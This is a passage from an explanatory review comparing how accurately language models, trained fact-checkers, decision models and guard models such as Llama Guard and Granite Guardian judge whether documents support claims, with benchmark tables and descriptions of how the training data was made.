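The smallest Llama model does no better than chance. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters adds 20 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion adds about five. Going from 70 to 405 billion makes no measurable difference, since each average is uncertain by about a point either way. Qwen3 4B scores higher than a Llama model twice its size, but it is newer, reasons before answering and had a different prompt, so the table can't show which of these made the difference.

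About half of the gain from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 32B comes from two datasets, WiCE (68.9% to 80.6%) and ClaimVerify (64.8% to 73.3%). Both contain claims to be checked against web pages, and ClaimVerify has the longest documents in the benchmark. On FactCheck-GPT, whose documents are short, the 4B model did as well as the 32B model. This suggests that a small model may be good enough for short passages, while long documents justify a larger one.

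These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable in general. They may still not score much higher here, because disputed labels limit the score any checker can reach.

The apparent plateau among large models also depends on the test. On the leaderboard, Llama 3.1 405B scores 74.4% and Llama 3.3 70B scores 74.5%. In the sample that Seo and colleagues drew from the same eleven datasets, the larger model had a macro F1 of 83.7 and the smaller one 77.7. Correcting the labels barely changed this gap, since the scores were 76.1 and 70.4 beforehand. The step-by-step prompt and the removal of vague claims are more likely reasons for it.

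### What worked examples add

Seo and colleagues also gave twelve general-purpose models nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Each example had a document, a claim and a chain of reasoning. Models such as GPT-4o drafted the reasoning, and the researchers checked and refined it. Eleven of the twelve improved. The table gives macro F1 for six of them on ClearFacts, the cleaned set of claims. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's breakdown by type of ambiguity, show how many of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts each model accepted as supported.

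| Model | F1, no examples | F1, nine examples | Ambiguous claims accepted, no examples | Ambiguous claims accepted, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 89% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85% | 62% |
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 86% | 60% |

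(One table in the paper repeats 81.2 as the few-shot score of Qwen2.5 32B, which would mean no gain, but the more detailed results give 83.9.)

The choice of examples made little difference. With four other sets of nine examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, and Llama 3.1 8B between 73.4 and 75.1. The gains varied by type of claim. Llama 3.3 70B gained nine points on the LLM-AggreFact claims but only three on CoverBench, because nine examples can't cover its tables and other unusual formats. o1 lost three points on CoverBench.

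Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because fact-checking has many borderline cases that are hard to describe in instructions. The last two columns suggest that examples also help simply by making the models stricter. Without examples, these models accepted almost nine in ten ambiguous claims, and they accepted fewer with the few-shot prompt. Qwen2.5 32B, whose behaviour changed least, also gained least.

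Claude 3.7 Sonnet, apparently the only model that got worse with the few-shot prompt, fits this explanation. Its score on the LLM-AggreFact claims fell from 88.1 to 86.2. It was already strict without examples, accepting 56% of the ambiguous claims, and the few-shot prompt lowered that to 39%, so it may have become too strict.

The few-shot prompt also had stricter instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone. Testing those instructions without the examples would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test. The test would be worth running because nine documents with reasoning make every prompt much longer, while a stricter sentence adds very little.

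### Checking without a document

People often ask a chatbot whether something is true without giving it any text to check it against, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, using 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The models had to answer "true", "false" or, if they could not decide, "no verdict".

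| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct verdicts as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

The last column shows the share of claims that got a verdict multiplied by the accuracy on those claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it answered, but it answered so seldom that the older GPT-3.5 gave more correct verdicts overall. It is sensible for a model to decline claims it would have got wrong, but GPT-4o was still wrong on more than a quarter of the claims it judged.

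When there is a document, a model has much less reason to abstain, and a developer can treat "no verdict" as "unsupported".

Some of the correct answers may not have come from knowledge. GPT-4o did better on claims from after its training data ended (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%), though one would expect the opposite if it were remembering facts. It also did better on claims phrased as opinions (78.8%) than on those phrased as facts (64.8%). Saju and colleagues suggest that models partly judge by tone and plausibility, though they add that OpenAI may have updated its models with later data.

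Models check claims much more accurately when they can search the web. Putta and colleagues tested models on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims labelled as supported, refuted, having conflicting evidence or not having enough evidence. GPT-4o got 53.2% right from memory and 74.6% with web search. Qwen3-4B got 52.0% from memory and 76.4% inside their system, in which it plans searches, summarizes each page, decides whether it needs more evidence and gives a verdict.

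Answering "refuted" every time would have beaten both models' scores from memory, because fact-checkers had refuted 61% of these claims. GPT-4o's score with search is probably too high, because the search often found the fact-checkers' own published articles, while the researchers' system excluded anything published after the claim. The 1.8-point gap between those two systems is within the margin of error for 500 claims. The result still shows that a 4-billion-parameter model with good evidence can do far better than a much larger one working from memory.

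The gap was larger still in *TRILOGUE*. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning turned off, had a macro F1 of 14.1 when given only the claim and 62.1 when also given the right evidence. Answering "true" every time would have scored about 23, so the model probably answered "not enough information" for most claims. That would be reasonable, because the claims came from dialogues about Kazakhstani news, some of them based on deliberately altered articles, and a model without the original article had little basis for judging them.

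Answers from chatbots can also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. Full Fact tested answers to questions rather than verdicts on claims, but outdated information would affect both. If the prompt includes a dated document, the reader can at least see how old the evidence is.

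### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

A model that has a document may still answer from memory. Accuracy can't reveal this when the document and the model's memory agree, as they usually do for well-known facts. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for it by taking the evidence away. Their procedure runs as follows:

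1. The model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and cites the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this until they have deleted evidence four times.

If the deleted sentences were the only evidence, the model should switch to "not enough information". One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence stating this was deleted, a Llama model still answered "support" and cited an unrelated sentence.

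The main measure is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

Here a₀ is the accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ is the accuracy after one deletion. The ideal value is 100%. The table gives results for FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles, and the loss after four deletions for SciFact, the set of scientific claims.

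| Model | FEVER accuracy, all evidence | Lost after one deletion | Lost after four | SciFact, lost after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 15.4% |

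GPT-4o mini kept 45% of its accuracy after the first deletion, which removed the sentences it had cited. Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but this result doesn't prove that. Documents often repeat information, and a model that cited only one of two equivalent sentences would be right not to change its answer. The later deletions are better evidence because they remove most of the repetition. By then Qwen and Gemini had lost nearly all their accuracy, which suggests that they were mostly using the text. GPT-4o mini and Llama kept 22% and 32% of theirs on FEVER but much less on SciFact. We would expect this if they were relying on memory, because models are more likely to remember facts from Wikipedia than findings from individual research papers.

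Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best accuracy in the table and by far the least sensitivity. The low sensitivity may have more to do with the training data than with memory, because every training example contained enough evidence for a verdict and "not enough information" was never the right answer.

To fix this, the researchers used each training example twice, once complete and once without its supporting sentences, with "not enough information" as the correct answer to the second version. On FEVER, the same Llama model then lost 99.1% of its accuracy after one deletion, while its accuracy with all the evidence stayed at 95.7%. On three datasets it had not trained on, it lost 92% to 96%.

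The general-purpose models in this experiment were small or inexpensive. Stronger reasoning models may behave better, as they did when Lee and colleagues gave them wrong reference answers. A developer can test this by running the first round on their own documents, using claims that only one passage supports. If the model still answers "supported" after that passage is deleted, its verdict did not come from the document.

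## Models trained to check claims, and where prompting falls short of them

Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model to detect missing evidence by using each training example twice, once with its supporting sentences and once without. *MiniCheck* had used a more elaborate version of this idea in 2024. It needed thousands of labelled documents and claims, and collecting that many real errors is slow, so GPT-4 wrote examples in which removing one sentence changes the correct verdict.

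### How MiniCheck's training data works

Suppose the starting claim is "The museum opened in 1931, and Clara Voss designed it" (an invented example). The first method has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts. Here there are two, that the museum opened in 1931 and that Clara Voss designed it.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the opening date these might be "The museum opened two years after the town's bridge" and "The bridge opened in 1929". For the architect they might be "One architect designed both the museum and the library" and "Clara Voss designed the library".
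3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains the information in all four sentences but states neither conclusion. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the four sentences left out. Without the bridge's date, a reader can't work out when the museum opened, so the same claim is now unsupported. GPT-4 also checks whether the remaining information gives the missing fact away, and the researchers discard the document if it does.
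5. The researchers pair each document with the whole claim and with each fact on its own.

| Claim | Full document | Document without the bridge's date |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931, and Clara Voss designed it | Supported | Unsupported |
| The museum opened in 1931 | Supported | Unsupported |
| Clara Voss designed the museum | Supported | Supported |

Two facts yield three claims and five documents (the full one and four that are each missing one sentence). Pairing them gives up to 15 training examples, seven supported and eight unsupported. Shared words and topic don't help a model predict these labels, because one document supports a claim and a nearly identical one doesn't. The model has to check every fact and combine information from different sentences.

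The second method starts from documents written by people, which are closer to what a checker is used on. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers split that sentence into facts, delete sentences from that third one at a time, and have a model check which facts the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which may repeat some of its information in other words.

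Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, choosing examples that earlier models had misclassified. They then fine-tuned Flan-T5, a 770-million-parameter model, on all 35,000. The resulting model, MiniCheck, scored 74.7% on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact, against 75.3% for GPT-4, a difference well within the margin of error. Results on individual datasets varied more, with MiniCheck seven points ahead of GPT-4 on ClaimVerify and eight behind on WiCE.

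Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples themselves and settled their disagreements. The synthetic labels matched the agreed labels about 79% of the time, compared with about 86% for a single human reader.

Even so, the synthetic examples were essential. When trained on only the 21,000 ANLI examples, the same model scored 59.9%. Part of that shortfall came from the standard cut-off of 0.5, which suited this version badly. With a separate cut-off for each dataset, it scored 69.1%, against 75.1% for the full MiniCheck. The synthetic data therefore made the model about six points better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, and made the standard cut-off work without adjustment.

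The researchers also tried an easier way of making the data, in which GPT-4 summarized news articles and then inserted errors into the summaries. A model trained on this data did worse than chance on examples like the museum one.

Bespoke Labs later trained a 7-billion-parameter version, listed as MiniCheck 7B in the earlier tables, with synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. It scores 77.4% on the current eleven datasets. LLM-AggreFact credits the company's data curation, but that process is proprietary and the model is also nine times larger, so outsiders can't tell how much curation and size each contributed.

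### What later recipes add

The museum example needs two sentences from one document. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter checker, with claims that draw on several documents. To make these claims, a language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs", writes a question about it ("What is a computer program?") and finds the answer in another article. It repeats this several times and combines the resulting chain of facts into one claim. To make an unsupported version, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail.

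ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI to imitate answers and reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B. It reached a macro F1 of 83.8 on ClearFacts, the cleaned set of claims from the audit. A version trained on ANLI alone got 81.1, about the same as MiniCheck 7B (81.2).

ClearCheck's lead over MiniCheck 7B depends on the audit. With the original labels, ClearCheck scored 73.6 and MiniCheck 7B scored 73.4. Llama 3.1 405B, ClearCheck's teacher model, was one of the four models whose disagreements determined which labels people reviewed, so the corrected labels may slightly favor ClearCheck.

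Bergeron and colleagues trained HalluGuard, their 4-billion-parameter checker, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 86,024 web documents in 18 styles and write a supported or unsupported claim for each. Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. The researchers treated the larger model's answer as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. Training made the preferred answers more likely and widened the gap in likelihood between them and the rejected ones.

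The larger model isn't always right, so the researchers dropped pairs in which its verdict differed from the intended label. Of the rest, they kept only those where two other models both preferred the larger model's answer, which left 75,360 pairs. When two human experts checked 100 pairs, they agreed with each other on 75 and chose the larger model's answer in 71 of those.

Bergeron and colleagues' model scored 48.1% when trained only to imitate the preferred answers, and 75.7% when training also compared them with bad answers. They conclude that this comparison is crucial. But a score below 50% suggests that the imitation-only model, like the untrained Qwen3-0.6B, failed mostly because its answers were in the wrong format.

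In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 with only 1 billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations for the training claims, and the researchers kept the 24,100 for which GPT-4o mini's verdict matched the human label.

| Version of the 1-billion-parameter model | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
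|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 55.7% |
| Untrained, prompted to reason step by step | 51.4% |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 57.5% |
| Trained to reason, then give the verdict | 78.1% |
| The same, then trained further with rewards for correct verdicts | 74.2% |

Prompting such a small model to reason did not help until it had been given examples of good reasoning. The extra training with rewards lowered its score. After a manual check, the researchers reported that this training made the model more likely to answer "yes" when a claim reused the document's phrases, a known shortcut based on word overlap.

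ThinknCheck's 78.1% is slightly above MiniCheck 7B's 77.4%, but the comparison isn't fair. ThinknCheck was trained on claims from the development split of LLM-AggreFact, which have the same source datasets and labelling conventions as the test claims, while MiniCheck was not.

The 57.5% for the version without reasoning is also suspiciously low, since the original MiniCheck, which is smaller and writes no reasoning either, scored 74.7%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the version without reasoning got 21.7%, far below chance, which suggests that something went wrong with its output. Rao and colleagues also report exactly 50.0% for MiniCheck 7B on SciFact, but Seo and colleagues measured its macro F1 at 89.8 on a sample of the same claims. The different sample and metric can hardly explain so large a difference. Reasoning may well help a model this small, but probably by less than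 20 points.

### Decision models

In 2026 several companies released models that answer a question with a probability instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson call them decision models. A developer sends the claim and the document as separate fields, together with a question and a fixed list of answers such as "supported" and "not supported". The model returns one of those answers and a probability for each answer on the list, so there is no free-text reply that could be misread.

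Each of these models can also route customer requests or decide whether a message breaks a policy. Although they are not dedicated fact-checkers, they held the top five places on the leaderboard in November 2026.

| Model | Company | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
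| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | not listed | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | not listed | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% |

Developers can run the test on their own models and submit the results to the leaderboard, so these are probably the companies' own figures. Tests by outsiders have given lower scores. Hobbs and Hinson tested two unnamed commercial decision models that they use in their own product, and these scored 77.9% and 77.3% on the full test. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a score of 73.3% for Jev on 495 claims from the development split (95% interval 68.5% to 77.9%). Those claims differed from the ones in the official test, and a company probably knows better than its customers how to word the question for its own model.

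Jev's probabilities are useful but not exact. On those 495 claims, they had an AUC of 0.868 for separating supported claims from unsupported ones, but only 0.722 for separating Jev's correct verdicts from its mistakes. Among claims to which Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported according to the human labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, but a developer should still test the probabilities before taking them literally.

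### The same model before and after training

Comparing two models mixes the effect of training with differences in size, age and prompt. Several studies avoid most of these other differences by testing one model before and after training.

| Base model | Trained version | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | ThinknCheck | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 55.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | HalluGuard | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 73.8 | 75.7 |
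| Llama 3.1 8B | ClearCheck | ClearFacts, macro F1 | 67.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned by Deng and colleagues | FEVER, accuracy | 83.1 | 96.2 |

Training helped in every case, but the gains varied widely. The result in the last row should be read with caution, because that model barely changed its answers when the researchers deleted the evidence.

For Llama 3.1 8B on ClearFacts, putting nine worked examples in the prompt recovered about 40% of what training gained.

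Qwen3 4B gained least, perhaps because it already reasoned before answering and started less than four points behind Qwen3-32B, the model it was learning from. Nearly all of its gain came from WiCE (up 11.2 points) and ClaimVerify (up 8.8), the two datasets on which it had been furthest behind the 32B model. After training, it matched the larger model on both. Its score on AggreFact-CNN fell by 3.8 points.

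Training may matter more when the labelling convention is hard to describe in a prompt. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares models on a related task, sorting 900 Reddit comments into those that express belief in a false claim, those that correct it, and the rest. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, reached a macro F1 of 0.62 after fine-tuning on some of the comments. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50, and Llama 3 70B did no better than the 8B version. RoBERTa's training comments showed how the annotator labelled sarcasm and hints, while the prompted models were given only the wording of the labels. The advantage of training should be smaller for judging whether a document supports a claim, because that is easier to define.

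These experiments show that training improves small models, but none of them trained a frontier model, so they don't measure how much training would improve a large one.

### Trained models against the best general-purpose ones

On the eleven datasets, MiniCheck 7B scores 77.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2% and Qwen3 32B 77.6%. These differences are too small to rank the three. Training to check claims therefore gave a 7-billion-parameter model about the same accuracy as a model more than four times its size that was not trained specifically for this task. Among the newer models, the 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 (77.8%) also scores about the same as Qwen3 32B.

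Results were similar in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model on 2,992 of the test claims. With a single instruction and no examples, it scored 79.6%. The leaderboard's best model, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5% on the full test. The sample seems slightly easier than the full test, because the three systems that Hobbs and Hinson ran on both sets scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on the sample. The frontier model might therefore score about 79% on the full test, still level with the leaders.

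Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on their 495 claims. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%. The uncertainty on that gap is about five points either way, so either model could be clearly better. Repeating the test on Jev changed its score by 0.8 points, more than the gap between the two models.

Astra also did almost no reasoning in this test. The prompt asked for a one-word verdict at low reasoning effort, and the model used no reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. At high effort, with the same prompt, it scored 74.1% but typically still wrote only about 20 tokens of reasoning. The study doesn't show what Astra would score if a developer encouraged it to work through each claim.

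On average, prompting a frontier model is about as accurate as the best model trained to check claims. Small prompted models are less accurate, and even large ones may not beat the trained models on a given kind of text.

### Where each kind fails

Llama 3.1 8B scores below MiniCheck 7B on all eleven datasets, by 1.4 points on ExpertQA and by 10 or 11 points on WiCE, AggreFact-CNN and RAGTruth. The newer Qwen3 4B beats MiniCheck 7B on REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, where the documents are short, but trails it by 14 points on WiCE and by more than 10 on ClaimVerify.

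Dedicated checkers do worst on claims unlike their training data, such as CoverBench's claims about tables and Hover's multi-step claims. The table gives macro F1 from the audit by Seo and colleagues.

| Model | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI only | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck (ANLI and multi-step data) | 66.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, nine examples | 68.5 | 78.3 |
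| Llama 3.3 70B, nine examples | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| o1, nine examples | 75.1 | 85.3 |

(The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures, including 60.0 for MiniCheck 7B and 78.5 for o1 on CoverBench, but the gap is large in both versions.)

A Llama 3.1 8B not trained for fact-checking also scores about 60 on CoverBench in the appendix, so MiniCheck 7B is no better on these claims than an ordinary model of similar size. Training on ClearCheck's multi-step data closed just under half of the gap to o1 on CoverBench and more than half on Hover. The improvement on CoverBench is encouraging because the training data came from Wikipedia articles and didn't imitate the benchmark's mix of formats.

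Models trained to check claims are also weak at arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into documents and paired each with two claims, one stating the correct result and the other a plausible wrong one. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and MiniCheck 7B got 51.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to the training data raised ThinknCheck's score to 61.0%. Large general-purpose models handle school arithmetic well, so a developer whose claims contain totals or percentages has a good reason to prefer one.

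Decision models have trouble with long news articles. On AggreFact-CNN, where each claim is a whole summary, the six leading systems score between 63.9% and 67.8%, below the 69.9% scored by the original 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 97% and 98% of the correct summaries but caught only 37% and 33% of the faulty ones. A typical faulty summary is right except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped, and a model that gives a single verdict on the whole summary tends to accept it.

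The frontier model did better here, scoring 75.0% on the sampled claims. Do Rosario and Atef saw the same pattern, with 48.7% for Jev and 68.8% for Astra, though they had only seven faulty summaries.

GauntletScore, the product that Hobbs and Hinson sell, is meant to fix this by breaking claims into parts. Both decision models answer questions about each part. The frontier model also reads any claim that they don't both confidently find supported, which was about 80% of the claims. A fixed formula starts from even odds and adjusts them with each answer, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it.

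By its makers' own test, GauntletScore got 76.5% on AggreFact-CNN, the best result on the leaderboard, but with so few faulty summaries the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 83%. Of the 15 claims there that it got right and the first decision model got wrong, eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. (AI agents did this error analysis, and nobody checked it by hand.)

Breaking claims up made GauntletScore too strict on WiCE, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the first decision model alone accepted 88%. In a sample of its mistakes, it often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial missing detail.

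GauntletScore beat the two decision models by 1.7 and 2.2 points on the full test. On the sample, it beat the frontier model alone by 0.4 points (interval −0.7 to 1.4), so most of the benefit may come from including the frontier model. GauntletScore does record which model objected to which part of a claim, information that a decision model's probability or a one-word verdict doesn't include.

### Strict and permissive checkers

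Jev and Astra differ in strictness, as do the two GauntletScore models mentioned earlier. The first four rows of the table are averages over the eleven datasets in the sample of 2,992 claims. The last two are calculated from the counts Do Rosario and Atef report for all 495 of their claims together.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| First decision model in GauntletScore | 89.5% | 67.8% |
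| Second decision model in GauntletScore | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Frontier model in GauntletScore | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore as a whole | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Jev | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.4% | 85.9% |

In both studies, the decision models are more permissive than the frontier model. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, and Astra accepted 28. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the gap in their overall scores.

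The choice between the two profiles depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. The first decision model would miss about 32 of them and wrongly flag 95 supported claims. The stricter frontier model would miss about 20 and wrongly flag 183, so it would catch 12 more errors but raise 88 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a medical summary, but an editor who has to check every flag might soon stop taking them seriously.

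A model's strictness depends on the prompt and the cut-off as well as on its training, and general-purpose models are not inherently strict. In Godbole and Jia's comparison on ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo was permissive and MiniCheck 7B was strict. Worked examples and stricter instructions also made most general-purpose models accept fewer ambiguous claims.

Models of different kinds also share many mistakes. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, three times the number expected if their errors were independent. Some of these claims are probably hard, and some are probably mislabelled, as many claims in the audit were. Exactly one of the two models was right on another 75 claims, which gives a developer some reason to combine them.

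Before choosing between a strict and a permissive model, a developer should check whether each model's strictness can be adjusted. Raising a decision model's cut-off above 0.5 makes it reject more claims. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide answer probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer can change its strictness only by rewording the prompt or by asking several times and requiring more than one "yes".

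## Guard models that judge both safety and grounding

A company that checks its chatbot's answers against documents often has to screen them for harmful content too. Guard models do this screening, but the original versions of two of the best known, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, have no category for unsupported statements. IBM's Granite Guardian checks for both harmful content and unsupported statements, which it treats as another type of risk.

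### Guard models without a grounding category

Llama Guard's prompt contains a list of forbidden categories of content, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. An "unsafe" verdict also lists the codes of the violated categories. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under "criminal planning".

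The researchers trained the model to follow whatever list of categories it receives by deleting the violated categories from some training prompts and changing the label to "safe". Advice to steal a tiger therefore counts as safe if the list doesn't mention crime. *MiniCheck* builds its training data in a similar way, but changes the evidence instead of the rules.

ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time. Its prompt contains the message, a written policy such as "No Hate Speech", and a question about whether the message violates the policy. The answer is "Yes" or "No", and *ShieldGemma* (2024) turns it into a score:

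p = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. Raising T or α moves the score closer to 0.5. The paper's tests use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the one given earlier for general-purpose models. For an overall verdict on harm, the researchers ran the model with every policy and took the highest score.

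| Guard model | What it looks for | Grounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, criminal planning | No |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, obscenity and profanity | No |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2024) | General harm, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence, jailbreaking, and three risks in answers based on documents, including lack of grounding | Yes |

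*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a successor to ShieldGemma that moderates images. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma should both classify the film claim as safe, since a wrong screening date is neither hateful nor dangerous.

Llama Guard accepts new categories written into its prompt, so a developer could try adding one for unsupported claims. But Inan and colleagues tested this only with other organizations' safety policies. The prompt also has no place for a grounding document, so the developer would have to paste it into the conversation.

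### How IBM labelled the safety data

Padhi and colleagues trained the first Granite Guardian on human-labelled safety data and on grounding data that came mostly from a language model and older datasets. For the safety data, they took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had one of three language models reply to each. Three people independently marked both the prompt and the response in each of the resulting 7,000 pairs as safe or unsafe and chose a category. Agreement ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking in responses to 0.89 for unethical behaviour in prompts.

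When the three annotators disagreed, Padhi and colleagues combined the labels in two ways. According to the conference version of the paper, the "strict" method marked a prompt unsafe if at least two annotators had done so, and the "relaxed" method did so if at least one had.

The researchers then used an early version of the model to find harder cases. From about 11,000 unlabelled pairs, they sent the annotators 1,000 on which the model was least certain, made up of 400 that it had classified as unsafe and 600 that it had classified as safe. It had classified only 409 responses as unsafe, so nearly all of those went to the annotators, however certain the model was about them.

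The annotators also labelled about 2,000 synthetic pairs. Some had prompts that only sound dangerous, like how to smash a ball in tennis, and others had disguised harmful requests.

People labelled about 10,000 pairs for safety. Their instructions covered bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and refusals, but not whether a document supported the response.

### How IBM made the grounding data

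The grounding data started from HotpotQA and SQuAD, two datasets of questions with passages and short answers. A language model received a passage, a question and the right answer, and wrote several variations. In one example from the paper, two passages about folk singers describe Peggy Seeger as an American who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to Ewan MacColl, and give MacColl's birth name as James Henry Miller. The question is what nationality Miller's wife was.

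| What the language model writes | Example | Risk it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | She is American | None |
| A wrong answer suggested by the passage | She is British | Lack of grounding |
| A true statement that doesn't answer the question | She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years | Irrelevant answer |
| A question the passage can't answer | What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father? | Irrelevant context |

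The wrong answer is tempting because the passage mentions Britain. The film claim, which misplaces a birth date, has the same kind of error.

The third row shows why Granite Guardian has a separate category for relevance. If someone asks when *Eat* was first shown and the chatbot replies with Mekas's birthday, the reply is grounded but doesn't answer the question.

IBM also used MNLI and SNLI, two older sets of sentence pairs that people labelled for entailment. The texts in both sets are much shorter than most documents in LLM-AggreFact.

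IBM made its synthetic examples by changing the answer and keeping the document. *MiniCheck*'s most distinctive examples do the reverse, changing the document and keeping the claim. IBM's method is simpler, but a model may learn to recognize wrong answers from their wording instead of checking them against the document. *MiniCheck*'s researchers had poor results with a similar method, in which GPT-4 inserted errors into summaries. MNLI and SNLI may have made up for some of this weakness. Unlike *MiniCheck*'s researchers, Padhi and colleagues report no human check of their synthetic grounding examples.

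According to the conference paper, the risk categories were balanced and equally weighted in the training data. If so, groundedness made up only around a tenth of that data.

### One template for every risk

Granite Guardian uses the same prompt template for every risk and inserts a written definition of the risk in question. For the film claim, the prompt has these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Content for the film claim |
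|---|---|
| Role | A "safety agent" that has to decide whether the assistant's message is harmful |
| Context | The text about *Eat* and Jonas Mekas |
| Assistant's message | The claim that Mekas first showed the film on December 24, 1922 |
| Risk definition | The definition of groundedness |
| Question | Is the message harmful according to the definition, "Yes" or "No"? |

The definition covers claims that the context doesn't support or that it directly contradicts, including invented details, misreadings and "unsupported extrapolations". The correct output is "Yes", because the risk is present. To check the same message for profanity, a developer replaces the definition and supplies the user's message instead of the document.

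The model can spell its answer in several ways, such as "Yes" or "yes" with a space in front, and each version has its own probability. Granite Guardian's score adds these up:

score_unsafe = Σ exp(LL(u)), summed over u in U_k

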